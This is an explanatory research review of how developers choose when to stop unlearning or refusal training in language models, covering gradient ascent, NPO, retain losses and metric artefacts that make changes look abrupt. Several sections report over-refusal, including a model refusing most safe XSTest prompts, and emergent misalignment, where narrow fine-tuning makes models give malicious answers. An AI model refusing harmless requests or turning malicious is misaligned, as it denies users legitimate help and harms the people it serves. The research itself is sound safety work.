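# Deciding when to stop removing a behaviour from a language model when the effect is abrupt

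## Removing a behaviour and choosing when to stop

Behaviour removal is further training meant to make a language model stop producing particular content or acting in a particular way. Developers use it when a publisher wants its books removed from a model, when a person asks them to erase private details, or when a model helps anyone who asks about making weapons. They have to decide when to stop, because the behaviour survives if they stop too early, and the model loses knowledge and habits they wanted to keep if they train for too long. In some runs the measurements barely change for many steps and then drop sharply within a few, which makes this decision harder than it would be if the effect grew evenly with training.

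### What further training does to a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, a program picks one of them, appends it to the text and computes the next set of probabilities. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers behind those probabilities, so that the tokens in the training text become more likely. The standard measure of fit is the negative log-likelihood (NLL): minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a text, usually averaged per token. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ of $|a|$ tokens it is

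$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\log P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}),$$

where $a_{<i}$ stands for the part of the answer before token $i$. A higher value means a less expected text.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.36, and the NLL is 0.34 per token. If further training lowers the three probabilities to 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of one in a thousand, and the NLL rises to 2.3. A model that guesses uniformly at random among 32,000 tokens would have an NLL of about 10.4. The NLL can rise above even that value, without limit, because a token's probability can keep shrinking towards zero.

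Fine-tuning is the same process on a small, chosen dataset. At each step the program takes a batch of examples, works out whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small), and changes all the weights slightly. The learning rate controls the size of these changes. A full pass through the dataset is called an epoch. The program occasionally saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and afterwards the developer can choose only among the saved checkpoints.

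The dose is how much of the intervention the model has received, measured in steps, examples, learning rate or the weight on some part of the loss. It can be tiny, as in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), where the refusal training took 60 steps, making three passes over 160 examples in batches of eight. During a run like that, the developer watches a target metric, which measures the behaviour being removed, and should also watch for collateral damage, the unintended loss of abilities or harmless behaviour.

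### Three kinds of intervention

Unlearning starts from two sets of examples. The forget set holds the examples whose influence or content has to go, and the retain set holds examples on which the model should behave as before. On the forget set the developer typically runs training in reverse, raising the NLL where ordinary training would lower it (gradient ascent), while on the retain set training runs the normal way. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, give the combined loss as

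$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}},$$

with $\lambda$ setting how much the retain set counts. Some methods instead teach the model to answer that it doesn't know. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, class those as suppression, since the knowledge may still sit in the weights. Either way the knowledge most at risk is whatever lies close to the forget set.

Invented facts make that risk easy to measure. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 make up 200 authors and 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, so that no model could have been trained on them before. The tester fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. In one of their runs, answers about the other invented authors got sharply worse, as did answers about the forgotten ones. Answers about real authors held up better, and general world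 knowledge hardly changed.

Refusal training works mostly by raising the probability of refusals. The data pair harmful requests with refusals and, usually, harmless requests with ordinary answers. Because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, making a refusal more likely lowers the probability of other replies, so the training doesn't have to penalise the harmful answer directly. *Before Retrieval Begins* used 80 harmful requests, matched in rotation with eight short refusals, and 80 benign instructions with answers from GPT-4o. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, and for harmless prompts they added a second loss that penalised drift from a frozen copy of the original model. The usual side effect of refusal training is over-refusal, in which the model refuses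 harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as one asking where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The share of safe prompts that a model refuses is a common measure of over-refusal, and *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) still used it.

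In other safety fine-tuning, the model learns mainly from comparisons or scores. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example holds two answers to one prompt, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The model can write the answers itself, as in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), where it wrote three to each harmful prompt and two to each harmless one, plus a refusal forced by a system instruction. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so that a clearly unsafe answer scored zero however helpful it was.

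Safety training can also damage general ability. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines a "safety tax" as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, and *Safety Tax* (2025) documents the trade-off in models trained first to reason and then to be safe. The size of the loss depends on more than the amount of training. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models lost a good deal of general ability and factual accuracy when they learned to refuse unsafe requests before learning to admit ignorance, but kept both when the order was reversed.

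### A standard for unlearning, and none for refusal

Unlearning has a natural yardstick, the retrained reference: a model trained without the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim at it. Their definition calls an unlearning method successful when

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau.$$

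Here $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ is a model trained only on the remaining data, and $\tau$ is a tolerance. $\mathcal{L}$ stands for a distribution over models, since training involves chance and even two models trained on the same remaining data would differ a little. Dist can be any sensible measure of difference, in the weights or in behaviour.

This standard can show both when too little has been removed and when too much has. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It scores six properties, including whether the model can still recite the text, whether it can answer questions about it, and whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data. On questions about the news articles in the forget set, the original model scored 63.9 out of 100 for overlap with the right answers, and the retrained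 reference, which had never seen those articles, still scored 33.1. A model can get part of an answer right by sensible guessing, so a method that drives the score to zero has removed more than the model learned from the forget set.

A retrained model may disappoint the person who asked for the deletion, because it can still give the "forgotten" answer if the same fact appears elsewhere in the permitted data, or it can invent a wrong one. Yoon and colleagues accept both outcomes, reasoning that a model that had never seen the data would behave the same way. Someone who wants the model to say nothing about a subject is asking for a different intervention. That seems right as a definition, but it won't satisfy a developer whose problem is what users can get the model to write.

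The time and money needed for retraining are the larger obstacle. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that making its open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, or $2.75 million. Around 47 of those days went on the base model, before any training in how to answer. According to Lee and colleagues, European data-protection law allows 30 days for a deletion request, so a full retraining would miss the deadline even if the developer were willing to pay for it. Further training takes far less computation. For the earlier OLMo 2 models, *mSFT* (2026) puts all the training after the base model at 0.3 to 0.5% of the total. Retraining also requires knowing what to leave out, and a fact or a skill may come from records that nobody has identified (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*).

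TOFU and MUSE avoid a full retraining by using fine-tuning to add the forget set to the model. The reference model then needs only one more fine-tuning run, on the retain set. Outside such tests, Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes for this reference, such as a checkpoint saved before training on the forget data or a smaller-scale retraining.

Refusal training has no counterpart to any of this. Its goal is a rule about conduct, which somebody has to write, so there is no forget set to leave out. The rule might have to settle, for example, whether a model that won't help build bombs should also decline general questions about the relevant chemistry. Yoon and colleagues use a case of this kind to show that the target depends on policy. Policies also change. Yuan and colleagues explain that OpenAI's earlier rule on illicit behaviour depended on whether the prompt asked for advice on wrongdoing,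 while the newer one depends on whether the answer would materially help someone do harm. A refusal that was correct under the earlier rule can be an error under the newer one, even if the model hasn't changed. López-Ávila and colleagues argue that even within one topic, a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant built on the same model may need different boundaries.

Even with the policy settled, whether a run appears to make progress can depend on the target metric. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tracked a small Llama model over five epochs of ordinary instruction training. The model's answers became less harmful according to one automated judge, but it complied with more of the risky requests according to another.

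### Stopping too early and stopping too late

Undershoot means stopping while the behaviour remains or can still be easily recovered. Overshoot means training beyond the intended level of removal. In unlearning, both errors affect the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the forgotten text. Lee and colleagues describe an NLL that is still too low after undershoot and abnormally high after overshoot. An outsider can use either to infer that the text was once in the training data.

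Removing too little is easier to miss than removing too much, because a model can decline to answer and still have the knowledge. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) therefore retrains unlearned models on 10% or 30% of the examples they were meant to forget and checks whether the rest comes back. When the aim is to make a model refuse harmful requests, going too far is often obvious to users. In *Safety for Whom?*, the model that gave the fewest harmful answers also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

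A stopping rule uses measurements to decide which checkpoint to keep or when to end training, and its threshold is the value that triggers the decision. Many projects don't use one. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports the final checkpoint, which is reproducible and saves effort, but the final checkpoint may not be the best. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), an Olmo 3 model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of one set of harmful requests before any safety training and to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. DPO then raised the rate, and reinforcement learning lowered it only to 3.9%. These stages differ in data and objective, so the figures don't show the effect of applying more of a single intervention.

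Xu and colleagues want evaluators to decide, before judging success, how much of the target behaviour may remain, how much ability the model must retain, and how much else may change. These limits define a window of acceptable doses, which opens when enough of the behaviour has gone and closes when the damage becomes too great. If a developer saves a checkpoint every 50 steps, a window from step 200 to step 400 contains several checkpoints, and the exact stopping rule hardly matters. A window from step 210 to step 240 contains none, so the developer must choose between a model that still misbehaves at step 200 and a damaged one at step 250. Abrupt removal is therefore a problem only when the damage occurs within the same few steps.

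In MUSE, Lee and colleagues checked each model after every epoch, for up to ten epochs, and stopped at the first check where its score on the retained news articles fell below the retrained reference model's 55.0. The original model scored 55.2, and the checkpoint chosen under this rule for plain gradient ascent scored 0.0. Any earlier score under 55.0 would have ended the run, so the score fell from at least 55.0 to 0.0 between two consecutive checks. TOFU gives an idea of how short such an interval can be. Maini and colleagues saw models start to produce gibberish after only two epochs of unlearning, which is about 25 steps on their largest forget set (400 pairs, 32 per step).

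## When a change is sharp and when it only looks sharp

A developer who checks the MUSE score only once per epoch can't tell whether it collapsed in a single step or fell steadily throughout the epoch, and the two cases call for different responses.

A sharp transition is a large change in a measurement over a small part of the dose range. To make that testable, suppose a run goes from dose 0 to dose $D$, and let $d_{10}$ and $d_{90}$ be the doses at which 10% and 90% of the total change has happened. The share of the run that the change takes up is then

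$$w = \frac{d_{90} - d_{10}}{D}.$$

The width $w$ is 0.8 for a measurement that falls in a straight line, and about 0.02 for one that falls almost entirely within 10 steps of a 500-step run. Any cut-off between these values for calling a change sharp is a convention, so anyone reporting a sharp change should give its width as well as its size. The size should also be well above the differences between repeated measurements of the same checkpoint.

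A large change over a narrow range can still be an artefact of how it was measured. Saving checkpoints more often shows whether the drop spreads over several steps, and scoring the same checkpoints with a second metric shows whether it depends on the metric. Training again with another random seed, which changes the order of the examples among other things, shows whether the drop recurs and at what dose.

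### All-or-nothing metrics

Some tests give credit only when a model reproduces a text exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains that if the model samples each token according to its probability, the chance of getting the whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a 20-token answer in which every token has probability $p$, that chance is $p^{20}$.

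| Probability of each token | NLL per token | Chance of the exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The model almost never reproduces all 20 tokens exactly once the probability it gives each one falls to 80%. That probability corresponds to an NLL of 0.22 per token, only about 2% of the way from zero to the 10.4 of random guessing. A score that counted correct tokens separately would fall only from 19.8 out of 20 to 16. Real tokens differ in probability, but the formula still holds if $p$ is the geometric mean of their probabilities.

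A small test set exaggerates the effect. TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 questions. If a model had a 1.2% chance of success on each, it would score exactly zero about 63% of the time.

This argument comes from a dispute over reports of "emergent abilities", tasks at which small models failed and large ones suddenly succeeded. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness could come from how the tasks were scored. In their mathematical model, the probability $p$ of a correct token rises smoothly with the number of parameters. A task that needs $L$ correct tokens in a row then has an accuracy of about $p^L$, which stays near zero for small models and rises sharply for large ones.

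Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, the improvement was gradual. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the hand-labelled emergent abilities appeared under one of two scores: exact string match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives a point only if the right option is the most probable. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced a jump in image-reconstruction networks whose error fell smoothly with size, by counting only the images with an error below a cut-off.

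Scores that give partial credit can also change abruptly. In their simulations, a text-overlap score called ROUGE-L-Sum fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. That score can combine matches from several reference answers, which favours models that make few mistakes, so the result may not apply to a test with one right answer per question.

Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim that every jump is an artefact, and later work found some that aren't. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored successive checkpoints on two multiple-choice tests by accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and squared error on the probabilities. All three improved only once the training loss fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that some jumps persist as two-peaked distributions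 across seeds, with some runs ending up with the ability and others without it. An average over seeds would therefore describe hardly any actual model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that metric choice explains some reported jumps but not all, and consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

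Averages can also hide abrupt changes. Barez and colleagues point out that a model's total loss can decline smoothly while individual abilities arrive abruptly at different times. The same could happen when abilities are removed. With a forget set of 400 questions, the model might lose each answer suddenly but at a different step, so the average would fall evenly. To find out, a developer would have to plot each question separately.

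Many unlearning tests use greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable next token. This also makes gradual changes look sharp, because an answer disappears from the output as soon as another token becomes even slightly more probable than one of the answer's own. The score can therefore drop to zero at a dose that has removed little. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives a hypothetical 50-token text whose first token has a probability of 1% and whose other 49 tokens have 99% each. Greedy decoding would never produce it, but its total probability is about 0.6%, so roughly one random sample in 160 would contain the whole text. *Leak@k* (2025) reports that most unlearning evaluations still rely on greedy decoding, and argues that sampling shows unlearned models have not forgotten. Once a sample includes the first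 sensitive token, the model becomes much more confident about the ones that follow.

### Widely spaced checkpoints

A reported change can be no narrower than the interval between two checks. In a run with ten checks, a change that happened within a single step would still appear to span a tenth of the dose range.

Some of the most closely spaced measurements come from work on emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. The model is gaining an unwanted behaviour rather than losing one, but the training and the measurement problem are much the same.

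In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) evaluated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct every two steps, at between 210 and 281 checkpoints per run. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for malice. On the more strongly corrupted of two medical datasets, the score began to rise at step 14 to 16 and reached 47 by step 20. A developer checking every 100 steps would have found a clean model at the start and a damaged one at the first check, and couldn't have told how fast it had changed. Checking every two steps narrows the steep part of the rise to around 1% of the run. Because the score was graded, the jump doesn't come from a yes-or-no metric. On mathematical data the onset came at step 160 to 186, but the score stayed below 1, which is too small a change to call a transition. The study ran each combination of subject and level of corruption only once, so it can't show whether another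 seed would have given the same timing.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, using two seeds. They saved about eight checkpoints per run and compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. Five models became misaligned with at least one seed, but only DeepSeek-V3.1 had the same last safe checkpoint with both, at step 8. It matched its copy up to that step and then became sharply more misaligned. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. The other three models became misaligned with only one seed.

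Even these onset steps depend partly on the method. Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe if its 720 answers show no statistically significant difference from the copy's 720. Under this test, a gap that widens gradually still has a single onset step, which would probably have come earlier with a larger sample.

### Jumps within a single step

In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) took measurements at every training step, the finest resolution possible. They trained SmolLM-360M, a model with 360 million parameters, for 50 steps on ten sentence openings. Each opening had a correct next word and a competing near-synonym, such as "longing" and "yearning". The training was meant to make the model rank the correct word above the near-synonym, so this experiment also tests adding a behaviour.

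Their main measurement, $\Phi$, uses the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside it. $G_{ij}$ is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of tokens $i$ and $j$, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. With $g$ for the correct word, $c$ for its rival and $p_i$ for the probability of token $i$,

$$\Phi = \sum_i p_i\,(G_{ig}^2 - G_{ic}^2).$$

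Each candidate token counts in favour of whichever of the two words it resembles more, in proportion to its probability. A positive $\Phi$ means the correct word is ahead. The overlap between the two words, $G_{\max}$, is 0.847 for "longing" and "yearning" and 0.303 for "purpose" and its rival "meaning".

For "longing", $\Phi$ barely moved for nine steps and then rose by 0.686 in one. That step was 33.7 times the average and made up about two-thirds of the total change over the 50-step run. For "purpose", $\Phi$ drifted upwards from the start, and the largest step was only 4.3 times the average, or about 9% of the total change. Most of the other sentences fell in between, so "jump" and "drift" are two ends of a scale. The ratio also depends on the number of checks, and with five instead of 50 it could not exceed 5.

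Prakash and Dontabhaktuni call the jumps phantom because they found no matching reorganisation of the embeddings. $G_{\max}$ changed by less than 0.0002 over the 50 steps. To keep the embeddings fixed, they also trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Sharp jumps still appeared in another model, Pythia-70M. They therefore attribute the jumps to the softmax, the function that turns the model's raw token scores (logits) into probabilities.

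The softmax can make a steady change look uneven. Suppose each of the 20 tokens in an answer has a logit that is $z$ higher than that of its only plausible alternative, so that its probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and unlearning lowers $z$ at a constant rate from 10 to 0. The chance of exact reproduction, $p^{20}$, is still 0.95 when $z$ has fallen to 6, but only 0.08 when it reaches 2. The curve is nearly flat for the first 40% of the run and falls mostly in the next 40%, with a $w$ of about 0.3. This explains a flat stretch before a collapse. The exponent alone doesn't explain it, because if $p$ fell at a constant rate, $p^{20}$ would fall fastest at the start, when $p$ is close to 1.

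The paper's numbers for a one-step jump are inconsistent. It reports that the gap between the two words' logits grew by only 0.009 in the step where the probability of "longing" went from about 0.5 to about 0.95. That rise would take a gain of about 2.9 logits over all the alternatives combined. The reported gap uses embeddings rescaled to the same length, as Prakash and Dontabhaktuni acknowledge, so it isn't the quantity the softmax receives. The size of the jump is also doubtful. The paper gives $\Phi$ as 0.95 after the jump, but by its own formula a model that gave "longing" all the probability would score $1 - 0.847^2$, or 0.28. The flat stretch and the sudden rise may well be real, but the frozen embeddings rule out only one kind of internal change, because LoRA was still training other parts of the model.

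Their rule for predicting jumps multiplies the overlap by the learning rate $\eta$. A sentence should jump if

$$G_{\max} \times \eta > 7 \times 10^{-6}$$

and drift otherwise. At a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, the product is $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$ for "longing", which jumped, and $6.1 \times 10^{-6}$ for "purpose", which drifted. At $3 \times 10^{-5}$ the product for "purpose" rises to $9.1 \times 10^{-6}$, and it jumped too. The boundary rests on that one sentence at those two rates, in one model, and all the runs took the ten sentences in the same order. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni did predict a threshold for a model they had held out, to within 2.1%, but that threshold concerns whether the correct word overtakes its rival at all, however gradually.

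The part about the learning rate is more useful to a developer, because a higher learning rate makes each step change the model more. When SmolLM-360M was trained with LoRA at the same learning rate, its logits changed far more slowly and all the sharp jumps disappeared. Llama-3.2-1B kept all ten of its jumps under LoRA, and nobody has explained why. Still, a developer who sees a collapse within a single step can return to the last good checkpoint and repeat that part of training at a lower learning rate, to see whether usable checkpoints appear before the collapse.

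### A difference in the training data

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reported a sudden transition into broad misalignment in models trained with the smallest possible form of LoRA, in which each added matrix contributes a single direction. According to the summary in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the models learnt the directions for misalignment over a narrow window of training steps. The transition appeared in both the trained weights and measurements of misalignment, across several model families and sizes.

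Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, built on this set-up and asked whether good data could reverse the change. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. In some runs they trained it on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. In others the order was safe, risky, safe. To measure misalignment, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had gpt-4o-mini rate each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. They counted an answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score was above 50.

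Misalignment rose sharply as soon as the model trained on risky answers. It then vanished within about 40 safe examples, or five training steps, and a second round of risky answers didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues shortened them to about the same length, the removal was no longer permanent, and a second round of risky answers made the model misaligned again. They conclude that the rapid realignment had largely been an effect of length. They plot the misalignment rates for the length-matched runs but don't quantify how much of the speed remained. Forty long answers also contain more tokens than forty short ones, so counting examples made the dose look smaller than it was.

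Changing the data exposed this problem. Another checkpoint grid or seed would have missed it, because every run would have used the same mismatched answers. Refusal training may carry a similar risk, since refusals tend to be short and similar to one another. *Before Retrieval Begins*, for example, used only eight refusals for all its harmful requests. A sudden rise in refusals could partly mean that the model has learned a stock phrase.

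Rao and colleagues also looked for the transition in the weights that Turner and colleagues had described. They found an abrupt turn in the direction of the LoRA weights around step 200, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour and didn't recur in the later phases. They also saw no clear peak in the size of the gradient, which other researchers treat as an early warning. They used one model and mainly one dataset, so their results don't refute the original finding, but they do make the weights a doubtful guide to when behaviour changes. Their misalignment rate is also coarse because it is based on eight questions, so a changed answer to one of them can move it by 12.5 percentage points.

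### Which jumps should change a stopping decision

Whether a jump is an artefact depends on what the developer cares about. If a publisher objects to a model printing its passages word for word, the harm is exact reproduction, so a sudden drop in it is a real improvement even though the underlying probabilities change smoothly. The same drop is misleading if the developer wants to remove the model's knowledge of the passages.

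A stopping rule can trigger abruptly if its metric changes abruptly, even when everything else changes smoothly. For example, a rule that ends training once the chance of reproducing a 20-token answer falls below 1% will trigger while the average token still has a probability of about 79%. If the aim was to remove the knowledge, that is likely to be too early. A rule based on the NLL could let training continue past that point, because the NLL may show nothing unusual there. When a change looks sharp only because the checkpoints are far apart, the choice of stopping points is still limited, but saving more checkpoints fixes this. A misleading metric has to be replaced, and a confound requires new data. Anyone who had trusted the 40-example result would have stopped after five steps, with a model in which a little bad data could bring the behaviour back.

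Sharp damage to abilities that should survive is the most serious case, especially if it shows up in several metrics and on a fine grid. Even then, the damage may occur at a different step in another run. For Qwen3-235B, step 24 was the last safe checkpoint with the first seed, but stopping there with the second seed would have been 12 steps too late.

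## Why unlearning runs past its goal or stops short

The loss largely determines how closely a developer has to watch an unlearning run. Gradient ascent, the simplest choice, has no end point, so training continues past the intended level of forgetting until the model produces gibberish. With many newer losses, unlearning slows as the model forgets. When these losses are combined with a retain term, training tends to settle before the model matches the retrained reference, and more training doesn't close the gap.

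### Why gradient ascent runs away

If the model gives token $v$ the logit $z_v$, the log-probability of the token to be forgotten, $y$, is

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_v e^{z_v},$$

and its derivative with respect to the token's own logit is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y.$$

Ordinary training raises a token's logit in proportion to $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the token's probability, so the push fades as the model learns the token. Gradient ascent lowers the logit in proportion to the same quantity, so the push starts weak and grows as the model forgets the token. It is at 1% of full strength when $p_y$ is 0.99 and at 99% when $p_y$ is 0.01. When $p_y$ is one in a million, the push is almost at full strength even though there is nothing left to forget.

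This alone can produce a long flat stretch and then a collapse. Suppose the token has a single competitor, and each step lowers the gap between their logits by a small constant times $1-p$. About 85% of the steps needed to bring $p$ from 0.99 to 0.01 are taken before it reaches 0.9, another 9% between 0.9 and 0.5, and only 5% after that. Real runs mostly use AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. This enlarges the small early steps, so the flat stretch should be shorter in practice.

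Once $p$ is small, each step lowers its logarithm by about the same amount, so the NLL of the forgotten text rises without limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, called this "catastrophic collapse" and attributed it to the gradient, which does not shrink as $p$ falls. For a simple classifier with nearly unrelated examples, they proved that under gradient ascent the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps.

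The damage spreads because the same weights produce all of the model's text, and the forgotten answers consist largely of ordinary words. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this over about 60 steps of training Llama-2-7B to forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. At each step they estimated the harm to other data by taking the dot product of two gradients, one from the unlearning loss and one from the NLL on that other data. The harm closely followed the forgetting in size and timing, and most of it occurred between steps 20 and 40.

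Some models collapse much further than others. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results for two models trained to forget a Harry Potter book. Gradient ascent raised Llama-2-7B's negative log-likelihood (NLL) on ordinary Wikipedia text from 2.2 to 3.9 per token. It raised OPT-2.7B's from 2.7 to about 164, many times the NLL of random guessing.

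Zhang and colleagues also looked for the right time to stop a run. They compared the unlearned model with the retrained reference using a statistical test, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as a match. When forgetting two TOFU authors, they measured after every step. Gradient ascent came closest to the reference at the sixth step and then declined drastically. With ten or twenty authors, its measured p-value never reached 0.05. But they measured those runs only once per epoch, about every 6 and 12 steps respectively, so they may have missed a better checkpoint between measurements. They found no pattern in the right stopping time and warn that it "can be highly instance-dependent".

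### Negative preference optimisation slows the fall

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) as a remedy. They took the loss used in DPO and dropped the preferred answer, leaving only the answer to be avoided:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{P(a \mid q)}{P_0(a \mid q)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

$P$ is the probability that the current model gives to the whole answer, $P_0$ is the probability that the original model gave it, and $\beta$ is a constant the developer chooses. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, except that each example now carries a weight

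$$W = 2\sigma(\beta r), \qquad r = \log\frac{P(a \mid q)}{P_0(a \mid q)},$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$.

| $r$, with $\beta = 0.1$ | Average token's probability, relative to the original, in a 20-token answer | Weight $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| −10 | 61% | 0.54 |
| −50 | 8% | 0.013 |

At $r = -10$, the exact answer is about 22,000 times less likely than it was, and NPO still pushes at half strength. Below that, the weight shrinks exponentially, so with plain gradient descent each further drop of 10 in $r$ takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. In the same simplified setting as before, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In their TOFU runs, the match with the retrained reference levelled off after several epochs, whereas with gradient ascent it had peaked and then collapsed.

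NPO slows the fall in an answer's probability but does not set where it should stop. Its formula includes the original model and $\beta$, but not the retrained reference. The weight never reaches zero, and $\beta$ makes training slow down at the same relative drop for every answer, although a model that had never seen the data would find some answers easy to guess and others almost impossible. The slowdown also depends heavily on $\beta$. At 0.5, the value Wang and colleagues used, the weight has already fallen to 0.013 at $r = -10$, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

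Wang and colleagues restrained gradient ascent more directly, by multiplying each token's term in the loss by $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. At $\alpha = 5$, a token with a probability of 0.5 gets only 3% of the full weight. They describe the effect as a form of early stopping. When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget ten authors, gradient ascent reduced its utility from 0.63 to zero, while the weighted version kept it at 0.64. Utility is TOFU's combined score for what the model should still know. But the weighted version fell short of the unlearning goal, because its answers about the forgotten authors were still far from those of the retrained reference, with a p-value below one in ten million.

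Later results show that NPO can also collapse. In Pang and colleagues' comparison on the MUSE news articles, NPO erased the model's knowledge of the retained articles as completely as gradient ascent did. The optimiser may be part of the reason. The proof that NPO diverges slowly assumes plain gradient descent, whereas AdamW scales its updates back up when the gradient shrinks on all examples at once, which partly cancels the effect of the weight.

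### What a retain term adds

A retain term adds an objective that opposes the forgetting. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. Another version of the term penalises drift from the original model's probabilities on the retain set, measured by KL divergence. Pang and colleagues took the results for the five methods below from an earlier study. All scores run from 0 to 100.

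| Model | Reciting the forget set | Knowledge of the forget set | Knowledge of the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 27.5 | 6.7 |
| Gradient ascent with drift penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) points out that a model no longer able to write anything scores zero in the first two columns, just like one that has selectively forgotten. The collapse shows up only in the last column.

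After NPO with retain training, the model reproduced far less of the forgotten text than the reference did, but kept much more knowledge of its contents. It also lost about a quarter of its knowledge of the retained articles. Unlearning can therefore overshoot and undershoot at the same time. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) treats these as separate failures. Under-forgetting means that the information resurfaces under other phrasings or indirect questions, and over-forgetting means that the loss spreads to related concepts.

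Adding a retain term to gradient ascent doesn't necessarily give it an end point. The combined loss has no minimum if training can keep raising the NLL of the forget set without raising that of the retain set by a comparable amount. The retain term also doesn't directly protect knowledge that neither set covers. In the TOFU tests by Wang and colleagues, even with a drift penalty, gradient ascent reduced utility from 0.63 to 0.54 when the model had to forget two authors, and to zero when it had to forget ten or twenty.

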